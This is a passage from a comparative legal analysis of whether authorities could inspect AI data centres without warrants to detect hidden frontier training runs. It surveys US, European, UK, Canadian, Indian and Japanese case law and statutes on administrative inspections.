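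Los Angeles also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority replied that in 45 years the court had recognised only four such industries, each of which, unlike hotels, posed a clear and significant risk to public welfare. Hotels had to hold a licence, collect taxes, post their rates and keep the linen clean, but the majority said that if rules like those were enough, almost any business would qualify, and it cited briefs from Google and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on this point. Old laws that obliged innkeepers to take in travellers did not help the city, since they did not authorise searches. Even if hotels had been closely regulated, the ordinance would have failed two of the conditions in *Burger*, because the police could do their work with warrants and nothing limited which hotels they inspected. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*,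 wrote on the day of the decision that the court appeared to have narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) published two dissents with the ruling. Justice Scalia, joined by the Chief Justice and Justice Thomas, thought that a glance at one book in a public reception area was plainly reasonable. He considered the rules on hotels more detailed than the scrapyard rules in *Burger*, and noted that municipalities across at least 41 states had similar register laws. He argued that the short list of four industries proved little, because the court chooses which cases to hear and lower courts had accepted many more industries, including pharmacies and day-care centres. In his view the exception rested on what people expect when they enter a trade, not on whether the trade is dangerous.

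That last argument would be very useful to a compute agency, since anyone who opened a data centre after a licensing law took effect would expect inspectors, but the Court did not accept it. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected mainly to striking down the whole provision. He described five situations in which an officer could lawfully demand the register, such as a search for a kidnapper believed to be in the motel, and would have barred only the unconstitutional uses.

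### A Kansas kennel and a Texas workplace

*Johnson v. Smith* shows how an appeals court now applies *Patel* to a licensed business. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at a kennel on the Kansas homestead he shares with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. Under state law, anyone who applies for or accepts a kennel licence has conclusively consented to inspection. Since 2018 inspectors may not give notice of routine visits, and an owner who does not let them in within 30 minutes owes $200. The couple sued and a district judge dismissed the case, but the Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claim in June 2024.

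The court identified four factors that decide whether an industry is closely regulated: the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions regulate the industry in a similar way, and whether the industry would threaten public welfare if left unregulated. The court did not count the inspection clause itself as evidence of close regulation, because then any such clause would justify itself. It also declined to treat Johnson as part of the same industry as breeders and pet shops. On this point it followed a Fifth Circuit decision about a rule requiring charter boats to carry GPS trackers, which treated charter fishing as a separate industry from commercial fishing.

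Kansas's case was weak by those criteria. The state had allowed inspections of training kennels without a warrant for 33 years, which the court thought too short to carry much weight. The court found that 34 states had laws on pet businesses, but only nine seemed to allow routine surprise inspections of boarding or training kennels without a warrant. In *Burger*, 38 states had similar scrapyard laws. Dog training is not dangerous, and owners already watch how trainers treat their dogs. Kansas's detailed rules on feeding, cleaning and housing helped its case but did not outweigh the other factors.

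The court also wanted evidence from practice that Kansas inspectors could not enforce the rules without warrantless inspections. It pointed to earlier cases in which evidence about enforcement had counted against the government. In a case about Ohio precious-metal dealers, the state's chief examiner had testified that only one dealer in three years had refused to show his records. In another, about producers of sexually explicit films, the FBI had given notice before a third of its inspections and reported no faked records.

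The ruling has limits as a precedent for data centres. The judges were deciding whether to dismiss the case at the start, so they had to accept Johnson's allegations, and they left room for Kansas to prove otherwise. The point about customers also works differently in a data centre, because a dog's owner wants the trainer to obey the rules, while an AI developer with a secret training run wants the operator not to notice it. The revived lawsuit also includes an unconstitutional conditions claim against the consent clause.

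Judges sometimes refuse administrative warrants, as one did in the Texas case. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the federal government applied on 7 May 2025 for a warrant that would let immigration agents search any locked room at a business and seize people without lawful status. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison rejected the application on 27 May and a very similar one in June. An appeals court had approved such a warrant in 1981, in a case about the restaurant Blackie's House of Beef, but employers then faced no penalty for hiring unauthorised workers. Congress introduced civil and criminal penalties in 1986, and Edison concluded that a raid to investigate an employer's hiring was now "inherently criminal". He also objected that the agents wanted to look everywhere for anyone, and held that officials cannot use an administrative warrant to search for people at all.

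If other judges adopted the first of these reasons, it could cause a compute agency serious trouble, because a licensing law would almost certainly make some breaches a crime. But criminal penalties alone cannot turn an inspection into a police search. Breaking the Kansas kennel law is a misdemeanour, and the Tenth Circuit still analysed visits under it as administrative. *Burger* supports the same conclusion. Edison's decision does not bind other judges, and his objection to breadth is probably the part they will follow. An application for every log on all three customers would be open to that objection if it did not explain what the hospital group has to do with the suspected training run.

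### Time to hide the evidence

The US Supreme Court has twice rejected the usual objection that an operator who can demand a warrant can delete the logs while the agency gets one. It did so in *Barlow's* and *Patel*, mainly because an agency can get the warrant first and arrive without warning.

Scalia replied that this would force the police to get a warrant before every inspection, since they cannot know in advance which owners will refuse. Los Angeles had more than 2,000 motels, and he thought the cost could be prohibitive. There are far fewer large data centres. If a law covered 60 of them and required two visits a year, the agency would need 120 warrants a year, or about ten a month nationwide.

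The majority in *Patel* suggested that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the hotel's register until a hearing. Scalia found it absurd to protect a hotel from a quick look at its register by letting the police seize it instead. His objection would be stronger for a data centre if guarding the evidence meant switching off machines that a customer was paying for. It would be much weaker if the operator copied the logs onto a sealed drive that nobody could open until the judge had ruled.

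A training run is harder to preserve than a log because the developer can probably stop it remotely within minutes of hearing that inspectors are at the gate, and no guard in the machine hall could prevent that. An agency that hopes to catch a run in progress should therefore arrive with a warrant, rather than ask to enter and apply for one only if refused, and secure the machines before anyone inside can warn the developer. If it learns that someone is already deleting evidence, it can rely on the emergency exception to the warrant requirement. Many states also let judges consider warrant applications by telephone.

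Some evidence will not disappear in the time it takes to get a warrant. The Tenth Circuit observed that a kennel owner cannot undo chronic neglect that quickly. The chips would also still be there, and in the example the agency already has the power readings. The risk of losing evidence is therefore a good reason to let inspectors arrive unannounced, but a much weaker reason to let them arrive without a warrant.

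### Whether a data centre is closely regulated

Under present law, AI data centres are almost certainly not a closely regulated industry. They have no history of inspection, and the building, fire and tax rules they follow are much like the ones that failed to make hotels closely regulated. Nor is there anything comparable to the 38 state scrapyard laws. The majority in *Patel* also said that criminals can misuse practically any commercial premises. An operator would say the same of a data centre, which, like a hotel, rents space to customers and mostly does not know what they do there.

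The agency can fairly answer that scrapyards are not especially dangerous in themselves either. They counted because thieves needed somewhere to sell stolen cars and parts, just as a developer who wants to train a dangerous model needs a very large number of chips. The government would have to support that comparison with evidence, because the Tenth Circuit wanted facts showing that regulating the particular industry would reduce the harm. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to require it.

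A licensing statute could change the answer, but adding an inspection clause to a permit would not, because judges would set that clause aside and ask whether the law's other rules would lead an operator to expect surprise visits. They would then look at the industry's history, where the government would rely on the reasoning about nuclear power in *Dewey*. The Tenth Circuit reads that reasoning to mean that a new industry can qualify as closely regulated without any history if it poses a substantial new threat. Johnson's kennel was neither new nor dangerous, but a site built to train frontier models is new and may be dangerous enough to qualify.

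Much would then depend on how the statute defined the industry. A law that licensed every data centre with more than a few thousand chips would cover many used only to read medical scans or search documents, and their operators could argue, as the charter-boat captains did, that they are in a different business. A safer definition would cover only installations able to perform 10²⁶ operations within, say, six months. The developer's 30,000 chips would qualify. At the same 40 per cent of rated speed, the legal search company's 10,000 chips would need about nine and a half months and the hospital group's 5,000 about nineteen, so neither would be covered. Because the customers share a building, the statute would also have to say whether it licensed the whole site or only one section.

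A detailed federal law with a narrow definition and solid findings on danger would have a reasonable chance of qualifying. A general permit for data centres probably would not. Even the detailed law could still fail on necessity, because the small number of sites makes the law easier to justify but also means that getting warrants would take little work. The justices deferred to Congress on necessity in *Dewey*, but *Patel* and *Johnson* suggest that courts should ask for proof, and a new agency would have no enforcement record to provide it. The agency could build one by using warrants for its first two years and recording how often operators refused entry and whether any logs disappeared while it waited for a judge.

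## How European law limits entry to business premises

European courts have settled that officials may enter business premises without a judge's permission if a statute sets firm limits on the power and a court can afterwards review the whole inspection, including the facts that led to it. Because Europe has no short list of closely regulated industries, a legal challenge would be about how tightly the statute limits the inspectors and how much the court can review, rather than whether data centres belong on such a list.

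Two courts made most of this law. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg is the final authority on EU law in the 27 member states.

### From a law office to a shared server

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's private and family life, home and correspondence. Officials may interfere with these rights only if the law provides for it, the interference serves one of the aims Article 8 lists, such as national security or public safety, and it is "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means proportionate. The text does not mention companies.

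The Strasbourg court first applied the word "home" to an office in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992). Investigators had searched a lawyer's office, including four cabinets of client files, to identify the writer of an insulting letter to a judge. The court reasoned that people live much of their lives at work, and that *domicile*, the word in the French text, is broader than "home". Although a German judge had signed the warrant, the court found a breach because the warrant was too wide and the search intruded too far on clients' confidences. But it added that states might have more freedom to interfere with business premises than with private homes, and governments have since relied on that remark.

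Niemietz was an individual, and companies gained the same protection ten years later, in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002). The court held that Article 8 can cover a company's registered office, branches and other business premises. The case arose from inspections in November 1985, when French officials investigating road builders visited 56 companies at once and took several thousand documents. No judge had approved the visits, and a 1945 ordinance let the officials decide how many inspections to make, how long to stay and how much to take. The court found that France had breached Article 8.

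The case closest to a data centre inspection is *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013). Three companies shared a server, and tax officials auditing one of them demanded a copy of everything on it. The companies objected that most of the files had nothing to do with the audit and that some were employees' private messages. They handed over a backup tape in an envelope that was to stay sealed until the authorities had ruled on their complaint.

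The court found no breach, by five votes to two, although no judge had approved the demand. The companies had mixed their files without clear boundaries, so the officials did not have to accept the companies' account of which files mattered. The companies had also received plenty of warning, could complain before anyone read the tape, and could attend when officials opened it.

In the example, the hospital group and the legal search company share storage with the developer. Under *Bernh Larsen*, the operator probably could not block an inspection just because the equipment is shared. But the Court in that case relied heavily on safeguards in Norwegian law, and the imagined compute statute has none of them. The hospital's patients also did not choose to have their records stored beside a suspected training run.

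In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the Strasbourg court considered what the later review has to cover. The Czech competition office suspected several bakeries of fixing prices and inspected Delta Pekárny's premises in 2003. It fined the company for keeping some papers from the inspectors. No judge had approved the inspection, and Czech law offered no separate way to challenge it. The courts that reviewed the fine did not examine whether the office had good factual grounds for the inspection, how long the inspectors stayed or whether they looked at too much. The Strasbourg court accepted that a later review of both the law and the facts could make up for a missing warrant, but held by four votes to three that the company had not received such a review. The narrow vote suggests that judges who accept this principle can still disagree about whether a particular country's courts meet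 it.

### Italian tax inspections

Italian tax inspectors had a power much like the one in the imagined statute. In *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), businesses complained to the European Court of Human Rights about inspections in which officials examined, copied and sometimes seized accounts, invoices and other papers. The heads of the inspectors' own offices authorised the visits without having to explain why they had picked a particular business, and the law set few limits on what inspectors could look at once inside.

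The court held unanimously that Italy's statute left the authorities with almost unlimited discretion. A business could not challenge an inspection beforehand, and afterwards it could go to a tax court only if the visit had led to a tax demand. A compliant business that received no demand therefore had no reliable way to complain. The court told Italy to write rules stating when officials may inspect, add safeguards against abuse, and provide effective judicial review.

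Italy amended its law in 2025 to make officials give reasons for their visits. Rovagnati (2025), in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU*, argues that this does not comply with the European Court of Human Rights' judgment. The court has meanwhile kept ruling against the old system. In December 2025 it did so in *Agrisud 2014 s.r.l. semplificata and Others. v. Italy*, which covered eight more applications, according to a summary in the university database Law and Pluralism. It also ruled against Italy over a visit to a company's registered office that doubled as its representative's home, according to the journalists Mobili and Parente. A public prosecutor had authorised that visit. Evidently, authorisation from outside the agency is not enough if the law does not require the person giving it to check anything.

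The imagined compute statute would almost certainly fail this test, because "any reasonable time" and "relevant records" give the agency about as much freedom as the Italian tax office had. The tighter drafting that would satisfy *Burger* would fix much of this. But European law also requires that the operator have a way to challenge the inspection itself, even if the agency finds nothing and imposes no penalty, and drafters could easily overlook this.

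### Competition inspections in EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has for decades inspected companies unannounced to look for price-fixing and other breaches of competition law. These visits, which lawyers call dawn raids, are the best-tested example of warrantless inspection in Europe, and a compute agency could copy much of the procedure.

In January 1987 Commission officials tried to search the chemical company Hoechst for evidence of a plastics cartel. Hoechst turned them away because they had no German warrant. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989) the Court of Justice held that the right to inviolability of the home under EU law did not cover business premises, but that companies were protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intrusion. It also held that officials who met resistance could not force their way in and had to ask the national authorities for help under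 national procedures.

The Strasbourg cases soon made the first part of *Hoechst* look out of date. In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the Court of Justice took account of *Colas Est* and explained what a national judge should do when the Commission asks for help with an inspection. The judge checks that the inspection decision is genuine and that the force the Commission wants to use is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask the Commission to explain its suspicions, but may not demand its evidence or decide whether the inspection is a good idea. Only the EU courts can rule on whether the decision is lawful. The EU's 2003 competition regulation adopted these rules and also requires a national judge's approval before officials enter a director's home.

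A formal inspection decision must state its subject and purpose, and the Court of Justice holds the Commission to them. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the court rejected the German railway company's argument that the Commission needed a judge's approval in advance, because the EU courts could review everything later. But it annulled the decisions ordering the second and third of three inspections. Before the first, which was about the price of electricity for trains, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning a freight subsidiary. They came across documents on that complaint, and the Commission used them to justify the second inspection. A compute agency would risk a similar annulment if it briefed inspectors on a suspected breach of export controls before sending them to count chips.

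The Commission must also have reasonable grounds for suspicion before it enters business premises. It inspected the French supermarket group Intermarché in 2017, relying heavily on unrecorded interviews with suppliers. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the inspection decision, because the Commission had a duty to record such interviews and had too little lawful evidence without them. Inspectors of AI data centres may at first depend heavily on staff interviews, so an agency under a similar rule should record them from the first conversation.

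According to Mondaq's *Fishing expedition or legitimate dawn raid*, the EU's General Court, which hears these challenges first, has since held that the Commission needs sufficiently serious grounds for each period it wants to investigate. The agency in the example has suspicious power readings for fourteen weeks but has asked for eighteen months of logs. By this standard it would have to justify requesting the other fifteen months or so, and its request for the hospital group's logs would be even harder to defend.

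Until this year, it was unclear whether the same approach covered emails. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Landeck*, a case about an Austrian police investigation, that access to data on a phone generally needs prior review by a court or an independent body. Companies argued that competition officials should need the same permission to read staff emails. The law firm VBB (2025) reported that an Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, rejected that argument.

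The court largely agreed with that advice on 16 July 2026. Portugal's competition authority had seized emails in three investigations, one of them into the price of COVID-19 tests, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026). A public prosecutor had approved the seizures, but the companies argued that an investigating judge should have done so. The court accepted that business emails are protected communications. It still held that officials may seize them at business premises without a judge's prior approval, as long as the law strictly limits the power and a court can fully review the seizure afterwards.

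Two parts of the ruling should make a compute agency cautious. The court thought that approval by the Portuguese prosecutor, an independent judicial authority, probably helped to keep the seizures within limits. An agency that authorises its own visits would have less evidence that its seizures were kept within limits. The court also required prior review if inspectors want data from phones, computers or other storage that employees use for both work and private purposes, because such data can reveal a great deal about someone's private life.

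By the same reasoning, an inspector would probably need prior approval to open the hospital group's patient records, even though they are stored in a commercial building. Logs that record only which machines ran and when are closer to ordinary business records.

Court review after an inspection cannot fully protect trade secrets. A court can order the agency to destroy its copies or forbid it to use them, but an inspector who has studied a developer's code cannot forget it. Sealing the evidence, as was done with an envelope in the Norwegian case and a drive in an American one, partly solves this problem. It would work for logs and model weights, but it would not help an agency that needs to know within hours whether a dangerous run is still going on.

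### Entry and search in Germany

The Convention sets a minimum, and national constitutions can be stricter. Article 13 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, declares the home inviolable and allows searches only on a judge's order, except when delay would be dangerous. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1971 that "home" includes business premises, in a case about a dry-cleaning business that the local chamber of crafts wanted to inspect.

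But the court did not treat every official visit as a search. In German law, a search is a deliberate attempt to find people, things or facts that the occupier would not reveal voluntarily. For other visits, inspectors may enter business premises without a judge's approval if a specific statute authorises it, the visit is necessary for a legitimate purpose, and the statute makes clear what they may inspect and why. They must also come when the premises are normally open for business.

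Under this distinction, if the example's data centre stood in Frankfurt, inspectors could probably enter during working hours and check the chips against the register without a judge's approval. But the agency suspects that the developer is hiding a training run, and going through the machines and logs to find it looks very much like a search. The stronger the agency's grounds for suspicion, the more likely it is to need a judge. This is slightly odd, but it makes some sense because a routine visit involves no accusation. A German compute law should therefore provide for both routine visits and searches, and specify which rules apply when one turns into the other.

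### Powers of entry in the United Kingdom

British officials have no general right to enter private property. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), after the King's messengers broke into a writer's house and took his papers, the court held that they needed legal authority and had none. But Parliament can grant powers of entry, with or without a warrant, and has done so hundreds of times. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, courts interpret these powers to fit Article 8 of the Convention as far as they can. If an Act of Parliament cannot be made to fit, they may declare it incompatible, but it remains in force.

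The Competition Act 1998 shows how Parliament can set stricter conditions for more intrusive inspections. Officers may enter business premises without a warrant, normally after giving two working days' written notice. They don't have to give notice if they reasonably suspect that the occupier took part in the breach. They need a warrant to use force or carry out their own search.

Under a government code of practice, officials using many other entry powers should give notice, usually at least 48 hours, unless that would defeat the purpose of the visit. The agency's 24 hours would be less than this. The operator could raise this in court, although breaking the code does not by itself make an official liable.

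### Inspection powers that already reach data centres

Several laws already let officials inspect data centres or AI companies in Europe, but none lets an inspector enter a data centre simply to find out what its chips are computing. These laws are therefore more useful to a compute agency as models than as sources of authority.

| Power | Who may enter | Notice | Court review | Status on 5 December 2026 |
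|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive, Article 32 | National cybersecurity authorities | The directive sets no period and allows random checks | National courts | In force through national laws, due by October 2024 |
| DORA, Articles 36, 38 and 39 | EU financial supervisors | Reasonable notice, unless there is an emergency or notice would defeat the inspection | EU courts, after the decision | In force since January 2025 |
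| AI Act, Article 74 | National product regulators | Visits may be unannounced | National courts; a state may require a court order first | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Nobody; the Commission examines the model | Written request with a deadline | EU courts, after the decision | Full enforcement since August 2026 |
| UK network security rules, regulation 16 | Sector regulators and people they appoint | The regulation requires none | Tribunal appeal against penalties; judicial review of the inspection | In force for cloud providers; a bill would add data centres |

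NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, treats large companies that provide data centre or cloud services as essential. National authorities can visit these companies, order security audits, scan their systems and demand documents to check how well they protect their networks and deal with attacks. A secret training run on a well-protected machine would not breach the directive. NIS2 also leaves out data centres that a company runs only for itself, so a developer that owned its own chips might fall outside this category.

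Because NIS2 is a directive, national laws set the inspectors' exact powers, and many governments were late in passing theirs. Germany's took effect only in December 2025. German cybersecurity law lets inspectors in during usual operating hours, the fourth of the Constitutional Court's conditions, but this does little to limit inspections of a business that never closes.

DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of the financial sector, has the most carefully drafted entry power of the group. It applies to technology suppliers that the EU's financial supervisors have designated as critical. The first 19, named in November 2025, included Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses and two large data centre companies, Equinix and Digital Realty. Under Article 38, the supervisors can examine records, take copies and question staff. Article 39 lets them enter business premises and seal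 rooms or records. The formal decision ordering an inspection must state its subject and purpose, the date, the penalties for refusing, and the right to challenge the decision in the EU courts.

A supplier that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. National supervisors can also make banks stop using the supplier. DORA gives its inspectors no power to enter by force, whereas nuclear inspectors who meet resistance can seek a court order under Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty. Outside the EU, Article 36 of DORA allows inspections only if the supplier consents and the host country's authorities do not object. The regulation covers systems that support services to financial firms, so it would not apply to the data centre in the example, which has no financial customers.

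The AI Act is the EU law closest in subject to the inspection of AI data centres. Article 74 gives national regulators the EU's general product-safety powers, including the power to inspect without notice and to enter premises that a company uses for its business. These powers concern AI systems as products, and a data centre that only rents out machines probably does not count as the provider of the AI systems that run on them.

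Regulators can examine the training data of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. They can see source code only if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. A compute statute could require the same steps before anyone copies a customer's model. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, in some cases until December 2027.

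Article 92 concerns general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the example, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer's 30,000 chips would pass that level in under ten days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means if documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Article 92 does not provide for visits to the chips. The duty to give access also falls on developers who put models on the EU market, so the Commission would have trouble using Article 92 to find a model that the developer had never disclosed.

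British cyber law comes closer to granting a general inspection power. Regulation 16 of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 lets inspectors enter premises, except private homes, at any reasonable time if they have reasonable grounds to believe that entry "may be necessary or helpful". They can copy or remove anything they consider relevant, question people, run tests and order the company to preserve evidence. They must keep anything they remove secure, leave a notice describing it, and take proportionate steps to avoid disrupting the company's ability to meet its duties under the regulations.

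After *Italgomme*, an operator could fairly argue that "helpful" is too low a threshold and that the inspector has too much freedom to decide what is relevant. The government would reply that the regulations limit inspections to checking compliance with network security duties and that, unlike an Italian business, a British company can seek judicial review without waiting for a penalty. That reply is reasonably strong, but it depends on the judge being willing to examine the facts closely, which judges do not always do in judicial review.

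The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under these rules, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise them. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill would cover sites with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the company runs the site solely for its own needs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 45,000 in the example could use 31.5 megawatts by themselves, which is above both thresholds. Ofcom could therefore enter the site to check the operator's security, but not to find out whether a customer had trained a model.

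The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, includes a minister's statement that the bill is compatible with Convention rights. Ministers must state their view on compatibility for every government bill, and that view does not bind the courts.

A late amendment might extend the law to AI itself. The government tabled it on 19 October 2026, with detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and make them test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident in which someone lost oversight or control of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an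 example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. If the regulations are equally vague, they will be open to the same objection as the Italian tax law.

The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that a parliamentary committee has separately called for an AI safety law with a new regulator, and that the committee lists the lack of any statutory power to access models among the gaps. For now, the government's AI Security Institute can test a frontier model only if the developer agrees.

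## How Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and China treat inspections

Canada, India, Japan and South Korea all allow some inspections of business premises without a judge's permission, as European law does, but their judges apply different tests. Canadian judges mainly consider whether the state already regulates the trade, while Indian judges mainly consider how tightly the statute limits what officials can do. Japanese and South Korean judges ask whether the inspection is really a criminal investigation. Chinese police have explicit powers to enter data centres, and companies there have few ways to contest an inspection.

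### Canada

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects everyone, including companies, against unreasonable search or seizure. The Supreme Court of Canada read it strictly in *Hunter v. Southam Inc.* (1984). Competition officials had searched the offices of the *Edmonton Journal*, a Southam newspaper, under a law that let a member of the Restrictive Trade Practices Commission approve searches. The court held that a search without a warrant is unreasonable unless the state shows otherwise. It found that commission members could not approve searches as a neutral judge would, because the commission also had investigative functions. It also required reasonable grounds to believe that the premises contained evidence of an offence.

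If that rule governed compute inspections, the agency could not approve its own visits. It also could not make routine visits, because it would have no grounds to suspect most licence holders of wrongdoing.

Ten years later, in *Comité paritaire de l'industrie de la chemise v. Potash et Sélection Milton* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada took a much looser approach to regulated trades. A committee that enforced employment terms in Quebec's shirt industry heard that unpaid workers had sewn shirts for the Sélection Milton brand. Its inspectors went to the company twice and asked for a list of its sewing subcontracts, its pay register and access to the workshop. The company and its representative, Jonathan Potash, refused because the inspectors had no warrant, and they were prosecuted. The statute let inspectors examine pay records "at any reasonable time" and require any information they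 thought necessary. These powers are about as broad as those in the imagined compute statute.

The court upheld these powers. It accepted that the visit was a search and that copying documents was a seizure, so section 8 applied. But Justice La Forest reasoned that regulation serves important purposes and cannot work without inspections, and that people in a regulated trade expect less privacy. A fair balance therefore did not require prior authorisation on top of the statute, according to the passage quoted in Alexi's *Is a search warrant granted in a regulatory context sufficient to satisfy*.

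A licensed data centre would probably come under the *Potash* rule. Canadian courts recognise little expectation of privacy in any activity that the state routinely regulates, whereas American law has a short list of closely regulated industries. A more recent case, reported by the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs Canada, applied the same reasoning to a national survey for potato wart, a crop disease. The lack of earlier regulation would probably matter little once a detailed licensing law was in place.

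Department of Justice Canada's *Section 8* collects the decisions that limit the looser rule. Officials must stop using inspection powers once the main purpose of an inquiry is to establish that someone is liable to punishment. They then normally need a judge's authorisation, although investigators may use what inspectors had already lawfully collected. Officials can sometimes keep using inspection powers even when they reasonably suspect an offence. In the example, the agency could still enter to check whether the operator had met its reporting duty, despite the fourteen weeks of suspicious power readings.

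Canadian law on consent would help the customers. One person cannot waive another's rights under section 8, and consent from one user of a shared computer does not bind the others. An inspection clause in the operator's licence would therefore not count as the hospital group's consent. The legal search company has an even stronger position, because Canadian courts protect lawyer-client communications as strongly in regulatory inspections as in criminal cases.

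The Supreme Court of Canada now has a case before it on how much an agency can demand in writing. In 2023 the Ontario Securities Commission, which regulates the province's financial markets, began an inquiry into the crypto trading platform Binance. The commission asked for figures on Ontario accounts and fees, and for all communications about Ontario, or Canada generally, among the company's directors, staff, contractors and consultants since January 2021. The Ontario Court of Appeal ruled in 2025 that the demand for communications breached section 8. Justice Paciocco called it "staggering in its breadth" and held that a regulator needs a reasonable foundation for believing the documents it demands may be relevant.

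The legal scholar Paul Daly criticises that test in *Regulatory Searches and Seizures in the Digital Age* (Administrative Law Matters). In his view, the older cases require only relevance, and a regulator often cannot tell whether a document is relevant until it has read it. Paciocco answered that a regulator can still name the categories of document likely to be relevant. That seems right for a data centre, where logs are already sorted by customer and date. Daly also concedes that a stricter test may be appropriate now that a request for business records brings in far more private material than it did in the 1980s.

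According to McCarthy Tétrault's *One to watch*, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 21 May 2026 to hear the commission's appeal in *Ontario Securities Commission v. Binance Holdings Limited*. The court's docket shows that on 15 October the Chief Justice was still deciding which governments and regulators could intervene. If the Ontario ruling stands, the compute agency would probably have to limit its demand to the developer's logs for the fourteen weeks, much as it would under EU competition law.

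### India

The Indian Constitution has no clause on searches and does not mention privacy. Judges have derived these protections from Article 21, which covers life and personal liberty, and Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law and which the courts read as a ban on arbitrary power.

India's leading case on inspection is Chief Justice Lahoti's *Distt. Registrar & Collector, ... vs Canara Bank Etc* (2004). It concerned stamp duty, a tax on documents such as loan agreements. The national law of 1899 let officials inspect only papers in the custody of a public officer. In 1986 the state of Andhra Pradesh extended this to papers held by anyone. A person with written authorisation from the Collector (the senior district official) could enter any premises "at all reasonable times", take notes and seize documents. Inspectors went through customers' loan papers at the banks and told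 the banks to pay the missing duty and recover it from the customers. Banks, sugar companies and others filed 25 petitions, and the High Court struck the provision down.

The Supreme Court agreed. The Collector did not have to record any reasons for an inspection and could send anyone, including people outside the government. The section did not exclude private homes. Lahoti wrote that an authorised person could "go on rampage searching house after house" and might find nothing. The judges admitted that such abuse might be unlikely, but they found it sufficient that the wording allowed it.

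They also held that papers stay confidential after customers give them to a bank, and declined to follow a contrary American decision. Officials need some reasonable basis for thinking that such papers will reveal unpaid duty or fraud before they inspect them. The hospital group and the legal search company could rely directly on this requirement, since the agency has no evidence against either.

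The judgment in *Canara Bank* does not require a judge to approve inspections. Lahoti referred without criticism to the income tax law, which allows searches when an official has information that gives "reason to believe" they are justified, and noted that the courts had upheld such laws. An Indian compute statute could probably do without warrants if it named the rank of the officials who may inspect, made them write down their reasons first, and limited what they could take. The imagined statute does none of this. The agency's power readings would count as a reasonable basis for this visit, but they might not save the statute. The judges in *Canara Bank* suggested reading a reasonable-cause requirement into the section to save it, but ultimately held the amendment invalid.

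The agency would have a better argument on necessity than the tax officials had. The judges thought the state's revenue was adequately protected without the new power, because an unstamped document cannot be used as evidence in court until someone pays the duty. A developer who hides a training run faces no such automatic penalty and can use the finished model immediately.

Only two judges decided *Canara Bank*, and larger benches had cast doubt on a constitutional right to privacy in 1954 and 1962. In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges unanimously held that privacy is a fundamental right and overruled the older cases on that point. Under the leading opinion, an intrusion must have a basis in law and pass a proportionality test much like the European one. *Puttaswamy* was about individuals and did not settle how much privacy a company has. The operator would do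 better to argue that the statute is arbitrary under Article 14, which companies can invoke, and leave the privacy argument to patients and other people whose records are on the machines.

### Japan

Article 35 of the Japanese Constitution protects homes, papers and belongings against entry, search and seizure without a judge's warrant. Americans drafted much of the text after the Second World War with the Fourth Amendment in mind, but Japanese courts have developed their own approach to inspections.

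The main Japanese authority is the Kawasaki Minshō case. The Kawasaki tax office suspected that a trader had under-reported his income for 1962, and an official asked to see his sales and purchase ledgers. He refused, and prosecutors charged him with refusing an inspection. He argued that the tax law was unconstitutional because it compelled inspections without a warrant.

All fifteen judges of the Supreme Court of Japan rejected his argument in November 1972. They did correct the court below, which had held that Article 35 was about criminal procedure and did not directly apply to administrative inspections. The Supreme Court thought it wrong to exclude an inspection from Article 35 merely because its purpose was not criminal. It then gave four reasons why this one needed no warrant:

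1. The inspection served only to assess and collect tax fairly, not to establish criminal liability.
2. It did not generally work as a way of collecting criminal evidence. The law confined it to the business records and property of people with a defined connection to the tax, and suspicion of a crime played no part in setting those limits.
3. The pressure on the trader was indirect. He faced punishment if he refused without good reason, but nobody could force his door, and the penalty was not so severe that it amounted to physical force.
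4. The state could not collect tax fairly without effective inspections, and this degree of compulsion was not out of proportion to that need.

The judges weighed these points together, so it is unclear whether an inspection that failed one of them would need a warrant. They reached the same result in 1992 on a law that let officials enter buildings near Narita airport, where opponents had been fighting the airport's construction for years.

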